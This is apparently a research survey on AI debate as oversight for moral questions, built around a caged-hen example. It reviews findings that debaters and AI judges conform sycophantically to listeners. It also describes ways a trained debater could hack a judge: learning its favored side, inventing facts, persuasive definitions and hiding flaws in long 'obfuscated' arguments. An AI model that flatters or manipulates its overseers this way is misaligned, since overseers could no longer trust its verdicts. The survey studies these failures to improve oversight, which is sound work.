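| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

When the researchers used the API, three of the models cleared both people less often than coin flips would. Those three cleared both much more often on their consumer websites, while DeepSeek did so less often on its website. Hidden instructions on the websites might explain the differences, but Klem and Peters couldn't identify the cause. AI debaters may therefore not all start out with the same strong tendency to agree with their listeners, and a debater's instructions and settings may matter as much as the model.

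The tendency may also depend on the listener's view. In *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, users gave moral ratings of an act. Models moved most consistently toward negative ratings, while strongly positive ratings had little effect or pushed the models the other way. If debaters behaved similarly, they would follow a judge who condemned buying the eggs more readily than one who saw nothing wrong with it.

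### AI judges on hard legal cases

The other half of the problem is how AI judges respond to arguments when no agreed answer exists. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, studied 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one human judge had dissented in each, so legal experts had disagreed about the result. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each party. Suttle and Lillis then showed an argument for each party to 20 AI judges, which differed in the underlying model or in how much it reasoned.

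Suttle and Lillis couldn't measure accuracy, so they measured how much the choice of advocate affected who won. They assigned advocates to parties at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the judge ignored the quality of the arguments. The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

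The judges also had preferences about the cases themselves. A judge favored one party more than chance would explain in 40% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge and on what the advocates were given to work with. Verdicts depended on both what the judge already favored and who was arguing, which are the two parts of the log-odds sum.

To test whether stronger advocates won by making better points, the researchers gave all the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have helped the weaker ones catch up. The summary reduced the advocates' influence on 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and no single difference was statistically significant.

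Two law graduates also compared the advocates' arguments, and agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges therefore seem to respond to some features that these graduates didn't consider important. This is weak evidence of a flaw in the judges, because there were only two graduates and they often disagreed. Still, a trained debater could learn to exploit such features.

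In debates between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed 11% to 58% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. The highest rate came from a small model with minimal reasoning. Advocates had relatively little influence on that judge, and Suttle and Lillis think this was because it couldn't tell the arguments apart and was closer to choosing at random, not because it was independent.

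In a separate test by Suttle and Lillis, judges first decided a case alone and then read an argument for the party they had rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55% to 66% of the time when the argument came as a user's reply to that verdict, but only 11% to 18% of the time when it read the same kind of argument without seeing its earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, and argue that hearing two opposing advocates largely removes this problem for the judge, because there is no single user to agree with. However, it doesn't stop a debater from conforming to the judge, who is still the only listener the debater has to please.

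### Prompted models and trained debaters

All of these results on AI debaters, chatbots and judges come from prompted models, not from debaters trained on moral verdicts. The models' earlier training, often on people's ratings of their answers, may have taught them some of the behavior. Cheng and colleagues found that collections of human preferences used in such training reward social sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people also trusted sycophantic models more, and the researchers warn that users' positive feedback can amplify the problem.

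The people who gave those ratings didn't hear from an opponent who could point out the flattery. These experiments can't show whether an opponent would be enough to counter it on moral questions.

A debater trained with a single judge wouldn't need a description of the judge, since it could learn the judge's preferences from its rewards. In the simultaneous debates, the judge, Haiku, favored the same answer in about 84.5% of its verdicts on a typical question. A debater that learned to predict that answer and always defended it would win about as often. The best debater in the study, o3, won between 61% and 80% of its simultaneous debates against each of the other models when both argued both sides. With this judge, a debater would have won more often by learning which side to take than by learning to argue as well as o3.

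## What would make the judge's moral verdict correct?

A debater that wins by learning which answer the judge favors seems to earn its reward without being right. This complaint assumes that the judge can favor the wrong answer. The judge clearly can on the factual hen question, because whether cages shorten hens' lives doesn't depend on what the judge concludes. But suppose the judge ends the moral debate by concluding that buying the eggs is not wrong. Whether and how that verdict could be mistaken depends on what moral judgments mean and what makes them true. These are questions in metaethics, and philosophers still disagree about the answers.

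### Does the judge agree because the answer is right?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it, but they disagree about why. Socrates thinks the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how he uses it to classify qualities. A square tile is square whether or not anyone sees it that way, but Wright argues that the judgments of normal observers in good light determine which things are red.

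The question Plato's Euthyphro raises about the gods also applies to the judge. Suppose debate worked so well that the judge called an act wrong exactly when it was wrong. The judge might be detecting wrongness, as a thermometer detects heat, or the judge's verdict might be what makes the act wrong. A perfect record fits both explanations. If the judge is detecting wrongness, a clever enough debater could mislead it, whereas if the verdict makes the act wrong, a debater that changes the judge's mind also changes the right answer.

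### A fact independent of the judge

Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks, so a verdict of "not wrong" could be false even if every judge reached it. On this view, the verdict is evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on the judge. Suppose that, on such questions, judges choose the popular answer 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. A verdict for the popular answer then doubles the odds that it is right. If judges choose it 80% of the time whether or not it is right, their verdict is no evidence that it is right.

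Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learns that they believe this because of a pill designed to produce the belief. The belief may still be true, but the person no longer has any justification for it. They use the example to ask whether natural selection has undermined people's moral beliefs in the same way. If it has, the moral beliefs the judge brings to the debate are already undermined. A judge who learns that the winning debater would have defended whichever side the judge favored has a milder version of the problem. The debater's choice of side is no reason to trust its answer, but the judge can still check its arguments.

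Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, doubts that moral judgments represent independent facts. If two photographs of the same scene conflict, a camera was faulty or someone misused it. Likewise, if moral judgments represent facts as photographs do, then whenever two judges disagree, at least one must be ignorant, prejudiced, confused or otherwise unfit to judge. Wright doesn't expect realists to be able to show this for every dispute, and the disputes he lists include one about the moral status of animals.

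Wright also asks what moral facts explain. Ice on a pond explains why someone believes the pond is frozen, and also why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why a walker slips and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. The wrongness of buying eggs doesn't seem to explain anything until somebody recognizes it; the cages, for example, explain the hens' injuries without any appeal to wrongness.

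Realists can answer both points. Some identify wrongness with a natural property, such as causing needless suffering, which has many effects. Wright accepts that his argument does not persuade these realists. Others could say that careful thought may not be enough to discover the truth about hens, so two careful judges can disagree without either having reasoned badly. That answer defends realism but weakens the case for relying on verdicts, because the more often careful judges miss the truth, the less we can learn about it from their verdicts.

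In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), Williamson thinks the objections to realism are much weaker than people usually suppose. In one objection, the philosopher Sharon Street imagines communities that use the word "good" for different properties, with no standard outside everyone's attitudes to decide whose use is better. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) reports Williamson's reply that both communities may still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. Two groups of judges could then reach opposite verdicts about the eggs and both be right, because they would mean different things by "wrong".

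### What is right for this judge

According to simple subjectivism, a judge's moral verdict is correct if it matches the judge's own attitudes. A judge who says that buying eggs is wrong means "I disapprove of buying eggs." A sincere verdict is therefore correct unless the judge has misread their own feelings. Two judges who reach opposite verdicts can both be correct, and they don't contradict each other, because each is describing only their own attitude.

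Persuading the judge is now almost the same as being right. If the debater arguing for "wrong" gets the judge to disapprove of buying the eggs, "wrong" becomes true for that judge, just as "not wrong" would have been true if its opponent had won. Before the debate, the only fact for either debater to discover was how the judge already felt.

The verdict can still rest on a false belief. Suppose the judge approves of buying eggs from caged hens only because a debater falsely claimed that these hens outlive free-range ones. The verdict is correct as a report of the judge's attitude, but the judge would give up that attitude if they learned the truth.

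Simple subjectivism also makes it hard to say what a probability reward measures. If "wrong" only means "I disapprove", a judge who is 60% confident in "not wrong" must be unsure how they feel, or unsure about facts that would change how they feel. But most people who are undecided about the eggs would say they are unsure whether buying them is wrong, and that this is a different question.

In a thesis defending subjectivism, Mutch identifies the two main objections to it as the disagreement problem and the modal problem. The first is that people who argue about eggs seem to contradict each other, which they couldn't do if each were describing only their own feelings. The second is that subjectivism seems to imply that cruelty would have been fine if people had approved of it. Mutch thinks subjectivists can answer both, and defends an "idealizing" version of the view, on which moral truth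 depends on improved attitudes instead of the attitudes a person actually has.

### What would survive more thought

Several philosophers connect moral truth to what people would accept under better conditions. Michael Smith, for example, takes moral reasons to be those that would motivate ideal agents. Jaffro's *Are moral reasons response-dependent?* criticizes this view. In "Truth in Ethics", Wright suggests an account that needs no ideal agent. A moral claim would be true if it were superassertible, meaning that some body of information justifies it and it stays justified however much anyone adds to that information or improves it. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce had earlier defined truth as what inquiry would justify at an ideal limit, with all the relevant information in. Wright prefers superassertibility because we can understand what it means for a claim to stay justified without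 imagining a finished inquiry.

On these views, the verdict at the end of a debate is fallible evidence of the verdict that further good argument would support. A verdict of "not wrong" is mistaken if another week of good argument would defeat the case for it. A lasting verdict can also be mistaken, because a stubborn judge may hold an opinion for life after its justification has gone. A debater can therefore win the judge over, even permanently, without being right.

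Wright leaves open whether moral thinking tends to converge as people refine it or whether its standards belong to particular cultures, periods or age groups, so there may be no single better verdict to aim for. If the standards are local, a verdict of "wrong" might be durably justified among one group of judges and "not wrong" among another. The choice of judges would then help determine which answer the debaters learn to treat as correct.

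It is also hard to describe good conditions for moral judgment without assuming some of the answers. For color, Wright can specify normal eyesight and the light outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer day, and nobody needs to know which things are red to check whether those conditions hold. His moral example is the judgment that a remark by someone called Jones was culpably insensitive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright requires a judge who:

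- examines Jones's motives and the consequences of the remark, including those Jones could have foreseen
- makes no mistake of logic or nonmoral fact and considers everything morally relevant
- gives the matter full attention
- is a morally suitable person, with the right principles, intuitions or feelings
- has no doubt that all these conditions hold

The problem comes from requiring the judge to be morally suitable. We must already know a good deal about what is right and wrong to tell whether a judge is suitable, so the judge's opinion can't be what determines it. The requirement also nearly guarantees a correct verdict by definition. Wright concluded in 1988 that moral qualities don't behave like colors. He also concluded that they don't behave like shapes, because they lack the many effects that shapes have on other things.

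The same difficulty affects anyone who selects judges for the hen debate. Without deciding whether buying the eggs is wrong, they can check that a judge is alert, knows the facts about cages and reasons consistently. But requiring the judge to care about hens partly settles the debate before it starts, and without that requirement, someone who is completely indifferent to animals may qualify as an ideal judge.

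Another of Wright's examples concerns a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. Someone has to turn on the light to see its color, but the chameleon then turns green. Long reflection might likewise change a judge's values instead of revealing them. A person who reads about hens for a year may come to care about them more than before, and it isn't obvious that the later verdict is the correct answer to the question the earlier person asked.

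### Mistakes without moral facts

Expressivists hold that a moral judgment doesn't describe anything, not even the speaker's feelings. Someone who says that buying the eggs is wrong expresses disapproval of it, much as "hurrah" expresses enthusiasm. Simple subjectivism is similar, but it holds that the judge's verdict reports an attitude and is true if the judge has that attitude. Expressivists deny that the verdict reports anything, so on their view the judge's attitude doesn't make it true.

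Emotivism, which the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson developed from the 1930s on, is an early form of expressivism. Brand Blanshard objected in 1949 that if emotivism were true, the agony of a rabbit caught in a trap wouldn't be bad until somebody disapproved of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* (2011) answers that this confuses the question of what someone does in thinking that the agony is bad with the question of what would make it bad. Emotivism addresses only the first, so an emotivist can disapprove of suffering that nobody ever witnesses.

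On this view, a critic who calls a judge's verdict mistaken is expressing the opposite attitude, and usually points to something the judge overlooked. It is harder to explain how judges can suspect that they themselves are mistaken. Stevenson, quoted in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, suggests that people admit their fallibility by saying, "Many things that meet with my approval may not be right." They mean that they are prepared to change their minds, because there may be considerations they haven't weighed that ought to change their attitude. A judge who has just said "not wrong" can therefore have a good reason to hear another debate.

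The word "ought" is itself evaluative, so the expressivist has to explain it in the same way. This leads to a problem that Andy Egan raised in 2007 about a similar proposal by Simon Blackburn. Suppose a judge's approval of buying the eggs would survive every change the judge would count as an improvement. Other people can still call the approval mistaken, but it is hard to see what the judge could mean by wondering whether the approval is mistaken.

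Logic is another difficulty for expressivists. Wright considers an argument with two premises: stealing is wrong, and if stealing is wrong, then conniving at stealing is wrong. Someone who accepts both but denies that conniving at stealing is wrong has made an error of reasoning. On an early expressivist account by Blackburn, however, the second premise expresses approval of disapproving of conniving when one disapproves of stealing. The person then only lacks an attitude that they would approve of having. Wright objects that this is a failure to live up to one's values, when it should be a failure of rationality. Later expressivists have offered other accounts, and they need one that works in order to say that an inconsistent verdict about hens is irrational.

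Error theorists such as John Mackie take moral claims to be genuine descriptions but think the world contains nothing for them to describe. On this view, every claim that something is wrong is false, so the debater arguing "not wrong" deserves to win every debate, whatever the facts of the case. But some moral claims may still be more acceptable than others by a standard that people actually use in argument. If so, Wright reasonably asks, why not call the claims that meet that standard true?

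### Reasons and other ways of changing a mind

Stevenson's theory bears directly on debate because he studied how people settle moral arguments. *Facts and Values* (Stevenson, 1963) distinguishes disagreement in belief, where two people's beliefs can't both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where their preferences can't both be satisfied. Two people may disagree about eggs because only one of them thinks the hens suffer, and evidence about hens might end that dispute. They may also agree about every fact and still disagree because only one of them cares about the hens.

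Stevenson's example of the second kind is a dispute about welfare payments between a sympathetic person and a cold one. They might still disagree even if they knew all the consequences. But the sympathetic person could describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold one came to care about them. Stevenson calls this method persuasive and "not empirical or rational", but he doesn't scorn it, because he thinks people's characters grow only through this sort of influence.

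The rational methods change attitudes by giving reasons. For Stevenson, a reason is any factual statement that a speaker expects to change someone's attitude, whether or not it is a good one. The persuasive methods work directly through tone of voice, rhythm, metaphor and the emotional force of words. They include what he calls persuasive definitions, which keep a word's emotional force but change what it applies to. If a debater told the judge that "real cruelty" means enjoying an animal's pain, the judge might keep condemning cruelty but stop applying the word to cages.

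Stevenson's distinction between reasons and persuasion isn't quite the one a designer of debates would want. "Most of your neighbors buy these eggs" is a reason in his sense, because it is a factual statement that may change the judge's attitude, but it may work only by making the judge comfortable. A vivid description of a cage is partly persuasion, but it may help the judge understand what the hen's life is like.

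### MacIntyre's charge

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that modern society has a "culture of emotivism", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* puts it. He thinks that if moral talk only expresses one person's attitudes and tries to produce them in another, there is no difference between manipulating people and reasoning with them. To reason with someone is to offer considerations they can assess for themselves. *After Virtue, Chapter 3* (2025), a set of reader's notes, summarizes his contrast between emotivism and Kant's view that treating others as mere means is wrong. One of MacIntyre's typical modern figures is the manager, who takes the goal as given and cares only about reaching it efficiently. A debater with an assigned side and a reward for winning fits this description closely.

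*MacIntyre and the Emotivists* (Mahon, 2013) recounts a story that MacIntyre takes from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The followers of the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore believed that goodness was a real property that people could perceive directly. But according to Keynes, the people who won arguments were those who spoke with "the greatest appearance of clear, undoubting conviction". Moore showed his conviction by gasping in disbelief at his opponents, and Lytton Strachey by keeping a grim silence. MacIntyre concludes that these people were really expressing their preferences. Since they were moral realists, the story also shows that believing in moral facts doesn't stop people from winning arguments by their manner.

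An emotivist can reply that manipulation and reasoning are still distinct. Giving someone evidence differs from working on their feelings, and Stevenson described both at length. Which of them people *ought* to use is a moral question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and Stevenson's theory was not meant to answer moral questions. Emotivists can condemn manipulation as firmly as anyone. Some critics have called MacIntyre's account of Stevenson a travesty, though Mahon defends the account.

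This reply answers the claim that emotivists can't distinguish the two activities, but it doesn't give them what MacIntyre wants, a reason against manipulation that holds whatever anyone's attitudes are. In 1952, R. M. Hare looked for a middle way. According to the New World Encyclopedia, he wanted to defend rational moral argument against the "propaganda" he thought Stevenson encouraged. Hare treated moral judgments as prescriptions that apply to all relevantly similar cases. Someone who condemns keeping a dog in a tiny crate must therefore condemn the hen's cage too, or find a relevant difference. *The Problems with Emotivism* points out that MacIntyre thought his criticisms applied to Hare's theory as well.

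AI debate also lacks the cooperation that Stevenson considered important in moral argument, where each person may change the other's attitudes. The hen debaters get no reward for changing their minds, and a debater who has been assigned a side isn't allowed to. They try to change only the judge's attitudes. Whichever theory of moral judgment is right, a persuasive definition that sways the judge also earns them as much reward as evidence does.

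### The answer people would give after reflection

Irving and Askell avoid making their method depend on a metaethical theory. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they distinguish actions that people consider good from actions that are objectively good, even if most people disagree. They leave open whether any actions are objectively good, but say that this kind of good is "not yet available as a target for AI training". They aim for what people consider good, after correction.

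For Irving and Askell, the right answer is the one a person would give if they had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helped them avoid those biases. They call this reflective equilibrium. Philosophers more often use the term for a process of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together, as a judge might do with a principle about cruelty and their opinions about dogs and hens.

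Irving and Askell doubt that the idea is well defined for actual people. They quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a person is a perfectly rational being trapped inside "an error-prone psychological shell". Removing the errors may not leave a single set of values. They also expect disagreements between people and cultures to persist even at reflective equilibrium. They would count an AI system as aligned if it recognized such uncertainty and responded by choosing an action that was reasonable either way or by leaving the question to further human deliberation. They regard doing nothing as a usually safe fallback.

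Under this approach, the judge's verdict on the eggs is an estimate of an answer the judge will never give, and a debate may move the verdict toward that answer or away from it. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't satisfy every realist. Dale and Saad point out that some people are sadists, and that humanity's moral record makes its preferences a risky guide for powerful AI systems. One alternative they list is to aim at whatever the true moral theory recommends, but they concede that this is much harder to turn into a training method than measuring preferences. They also think the right target may depend on the system. An assistant that affects only its user might reasonably follow that user's preferences, while a system that could shape humanity's future shouldn't follow any single person's.

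### Defects that don't depend on the theory

If the judge says "not wrong" because a debater invented a death rate, the verdict is flawed on every view here that lets moral verdicts be better or worse. For the realist, it has lost evidence. For the believer in reflection, it may not last, and for the subjectivist, it rests on an attitude that the judge would abandon on learning the truth. The expressivist can criticize the judge for approving of cages that are good for hens, since no such cages exist. None of this shows that buying the eggs is wrong, because a verdict can rest on a falsehood and still be correct.

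Inconsistency is also a defect on all these views, if expressivists can explain how logic applies to moral judgments. A judge who condemns the dog's crate, accepts the hen's cage and admits that there is no relevant difference has to revise at least one of these judgments, though not necessarily the one about the cage.

The theories disagree about whether a verdict is correct when the judge has made no factual or logical mistake. For example, two judges might both say "not wrong". One knows all the relevant facts but was swayed by a debater's warm, confident tone. The other has reflected for years and still sees no reason to care about hens.

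| View | Verdict due to the debater's tone | Verdict of the reflective judge who doesn't care about hens |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | True or false, but the tone is no evidence either way | May be false, however long the judge reflects |
| Truth as what survives reflection | Correct only if good reasons would continue to support it | Probably correct, unless a good judge must care about hens |
| Simple subjectivism | Correct for this judge while the attitude lasts | Correct for this judge |
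| Expressivism | Open to criticism from anyone who objects to deciding that way | Mistaken, in the opinion of anyone who thinks hens matter |

Judge hacking means exploiting the judge's mistakes, so whether a debater has hacked the judge also depends on the theory of what makes a verdict correct. Inventing a death rate is a clear case of hacking. Winning by tone is hacking only if being moved by tone is a mistake, and a simple subjectivist can call it a mistake only if the judge would object to having decided that way. Many judges would object, and a designer could check by asking them.

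## How could anyone tell that a judge's moral verdict is mistaken?

On most theories of moral truth, a sincere judge can still reach the wrong verdict. If the judge wrongly concludes that cages don't shorten hens' lives, flock records can expose the mistake. It is much less clear what could expose a mistake in the verdict that buying eggs from caged hens is not wrong. One option is to check the smaller claims that support the verdict.

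### Where the arguments end

A debate breaks a question into sub-claims until the debaters reach one that the judge can decide. The debater for "wrong" might divide its case like this:

| Sub-claim | How someone might settle it |
|---|---|
| Hens suffer more in cages than in other housing | Records of injuries and deaths, plus some inference about what hens feel |
| When shoppers buy fewer of these eggs, farms cage fewer hens | Sales and farm data |
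| A hen's suffering matters morally | Intuitions about cases, such as the dog in the tiny crate |
| It is wrong to add to a harm even if one's own share is tiny | Intuitions about cases, such as a thousand people each taking a penny from the same beggar |
| The suffering matters more than the money saved | Weighing two unlike things |

Research could show that the judge was wrong about how caged hens live or how farms respond to sales. But if the judge thinks that hens don't matter, or that tiny contributions to a harm are harmless, a critic can only offer more cases and hope that the judge's reactions to them conflict. It may not be possible to break the comparison between suffering and money into simpler questions.

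A debate is only as reliable as the judge's answers at the points where the arguments end. Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes that these answers are always right. They give the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater names the first faulty step, and the two argue until they reach an inference so small that the judge can check it without knowing what all the words mean.

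A moral debate contains inferences like that too, such as the step from the dog's crate to the hen's cage. Even a judge with no opinion about animals can see that the step is valid if the two cases don't differ in any relevant way, but deciding whether they differ in a relevant way takes a moral judgment.

Irving and colleagues let a debate end when one debater resigns because it predicts that another statement wouldn't change the judge's mind. Resignation is a reasonable sign that the judge has understood the facts when the dispute is about whether a passport will arrive in time, but if the dispute is about whether hens matter morally, the debater might resign because the judge is right or because the judge is stubborn.

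A judge who rarely errs on the claims where debates end can still often reach the wrong verdict. Suppose a true conclusion depends on ten true sub-claims, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. An opponent who challenges a sub-claim at random wins 5% of the time, but an opponent who has learned which claims this judge gets wrong wins whenever there is at least one, which is about 40% of the time.

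Errors that nobody can predict are much less dangerous. In 2025, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute sketched an argument that debate could make an AI system safe. They worried only about systematic errors, because they expected random ones to average out during training. They also limited the argument to questions about AI research that involve no value judgments, partly because they expected people to have less systematic bias on such questions.

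### Adding up the reasons

Weighing suffering against money, like many judgments, means combining several lines of evidence, but a debate follows only one. Irving and colleagues recognized this problem in 2018. They suggested that one debater summarize all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, until the dispute comes down to a single consideration. This works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they weren't sure it gives the right answer in general.

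Suppose the debater for "not wrong" presents the hen question as a ledger, with +6 for cheap food, +1 for convenience and −5 for the hens' suffering, for a total of +2. If adding is the right method, the opponent only needs to show that one entry is wrong. If the suffering should count for −9, for example, the total becomes −2, so the whole debate can focus on that number.

But moral considerations often interact. The pleasure of eating an egg normally counts in favor of buying it, but the pleasure someone takes in a hen's pain doesn't count in favor of hurting the hen. How much a low price matters depends on whether the buyer could afford other food. So an opponent may have no single bad entry to point to, and may have to attack the way the ledger combines its entries instead.

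Irving and colleagues add that their method may fail if people can't formalize their criteria for judgment. Few people could write down how they weigh a hen's suffering against a higher grocery bill. A judge could be right about each consideration but weigh them badly, and checking the considerations one at a time wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

A judge who decides every end point correctly can still reach the wrong verdict if the debate never gets to the false sub-claim. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which human debaters argued about physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

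Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number that both debaters know has prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a size and claims that the number has no prime factor below that size and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number, which is far too hard. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because the judge could learn that factoring is difficult. But as far as they could tell, a debater could construct a less obvious version for every physics question they studied.

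The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of those two claims in the same way. In a version that uses formal logic, each round doubles the number of claims, and exactly one of them is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 50 at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one. The argument looks almost identical to an honest one of the same length because nearly every step is right.

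The weak point in a moral argument can be hard to find too. Suppose a hen with ten square meters of space has an acceptable life, and that taking away one square centimeter never makes an acceptable life unacceptable. After almost 100,000 steps, the hen is in a cage the size of a sheet of paper, and the argument implies that its life is still acceptable. Most people would reject that conclusion without being able to name the step that fails, and philosophers disagree about whether any single step does. A judge might dismiss the argument because the same reasoning, started from the cage, would show that life with ten square meters is unacceptable. But a debater could disguise the same series of small steps by using cases that look different from one another.

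Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. This standard is demanding even in physics. In the honest arguments they worked through, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about an end point to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Hardly anyone should be that confident about a disputed premise about hens either.

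They also think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove, step by step, to a layperson. If good moral judgment also depends partly on experience, the debater with the right answer may lose because nobody can spell out the reasons for it. A debater's loss is then weak evidence that their answer is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that a debater can no longer win by hiding a flaw in its argument. The first debater divides its argument into sub-claims, and the second assigns each a probability. The first must then say which probability is wrong and in which direction. If neither can locate the flaw, the second debater wins.

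This protection also makes the method reject correct arguments whose conclusions depend on small changes in the probabilities. The case against buying the eggs might be one of them. If it needs all five sub-claims in the table and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the whole case has a 59% chance of being true. Lowering each probability to 85% reduces this to 44%. The new rules still rely on human judgment at the end points, so they don't help with a judge who is wrong about whether hens matter.

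### Assuming that the judge is usually right

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to tolerate some errors at the end points without knowing where they are. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, which he calls ε (epsilon). Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. The debate then has three extra rules:

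1. Bob chooses which kinds of question to reject, on the grounds that the judge gets them wrong.
2. His choice may cover at most a fraction ε of all questions.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a question he has rejected, Bob replaces the judge's answer with his own.

When both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives that many errors. Suppose she argues that buying the eggs is wrong because the judge condemns the dog's crate. Bob can reject questions about dogs, and Alice then needs another argument, perhaps one about pigs or a general principle about cruelty. A conclusion that several independent arguments support is therefore more likely to survive than one that depends on a single intuition.

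The fraction depends on which questions are counted, and Irving doesn't specify them. People might answer 99% of everyday moral questions correctly. But trained debaters could steer a judge toward strange questions, such as whether it would be wrong to cage hens bred to be unable to feel pain, and the judge might get most of those wrong. We could then infer little about the debate from the low error rate on everyday questions.

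In practice, Bob's choice covers too many questions to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it whether to reject each question that comes up. The designers could test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. However, the copy would need to have thought through a lot in advance.

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. Dai replied that for many questions we would want people to answer, there is no source of right answers to compare theirs with. Contested moral questions are one example.

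Dai also suspected the rule might give Bob too much power, because the answers relevant to any one question may be a tiny fraction of all answers. Moral questions about hens are surely less than 1% of the moral questions people face. With ε set at 1%, Bob could reject all of the judge's answers about hens, and Alice would have to make her case without them.

Irving gave two answers to the question of how to choose ε. One was that more resources, such as a team with more expertise and time, sometimes produce more accurate answers. Comparing ordinary judges with such a team would give designers some idea of ε, provided they knew which set of questions to sample from.

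Comparing a judge's verdicts with an expert team's helps only as far as the team is accurate. Suppose the judge and the team disagree on 8% of yes-or-no moral questions. If the team is always right, the judge is wrong 8% of the time. If the team is wrong 5% of the time, the judge's error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. On contested questions, nobody knows the team's error rate. The comparison also can't reveal mistakes that the judge and the team share.

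Irving's other answer was that designers would raise ε until the method stopped making progress on some task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". It yields the largest ε that still allows progress, which may still be smaller than the judge's real error rate. It also requires designers to recognize progress. In AI research they can see whether an experiment worked, but they have no comparable sign when the question is the ethics of buying eggs.

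Another commenter on the proposal, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or flattered, and that manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. If so, ε can rise during training as the debaters get better at manipulation, so even an accurate measurement would go out of date.

### Looking for signs of error

Even without an answer key for disputed moral questions, researchers can test a judge on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, such as whether it is wrong to torture a cat for fun. They would assign one debater to defend the unpopular answer and count how often that debater wins. If it wins regularly, nobody should trust the judge's verdicts on disputed questions, such as how people should treat hens.

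A good result is less informative. After 300 such debates without a failure, researchers could be 95% confident that the failure rate on questions of this kind is below 1%. But people already have strong views about torturing cats, so the judge may just be hard to persuade. The test also leaves out contested questions by design. Widespread agreement can also be wrong, as it was in the many societies that accepted slavery.

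Irving and colleagues suggested another test in 2018. Researchers would pick a subject on which people answering alone tend to be biased, and see how the bias changes as debates go from one step to two or three. For example, they could describe the same cage to all the judges but show half of them a picture of a pretty hen and the other half a scruffy one. If the two groups' verdicts differ by 20 percentage points before the debate and 5 points after it, the debate has reduced the effect of the hen's looks.

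This check can detect a debate that leaves a known bias in place or makes it worse, but only if researchers already know about the bias and agree that looks are irrelevant. The gap between the two groups would also close if both settled on the same wrong answer. UK AISI's researchers recommend similar checks for subjects in which nobody can verify the answers, but they concede that judges may have undiscovered biases and that it is hard to say how low an error rate is low enough. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists "moral blind spots" among the reasons for systematic human error, but it assumes that every output has a quality that someone could in theory know.

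Researchers can also ask the judge's opinion after each speech. Irving and colleagues say that debate isn't working if every new statement still changes the judge's mind near the end. A steady opinion is less informative, since a judge who ignored the debate would have one too.

### Changing only the order or the wording

If a verdict changes because the judge heard the same cases in a different order or read the same facts in different words, one of the two verdicts is probably mistaken, even if researchers don't know which.

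Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's. The Daily Nous post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed such findings. For their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

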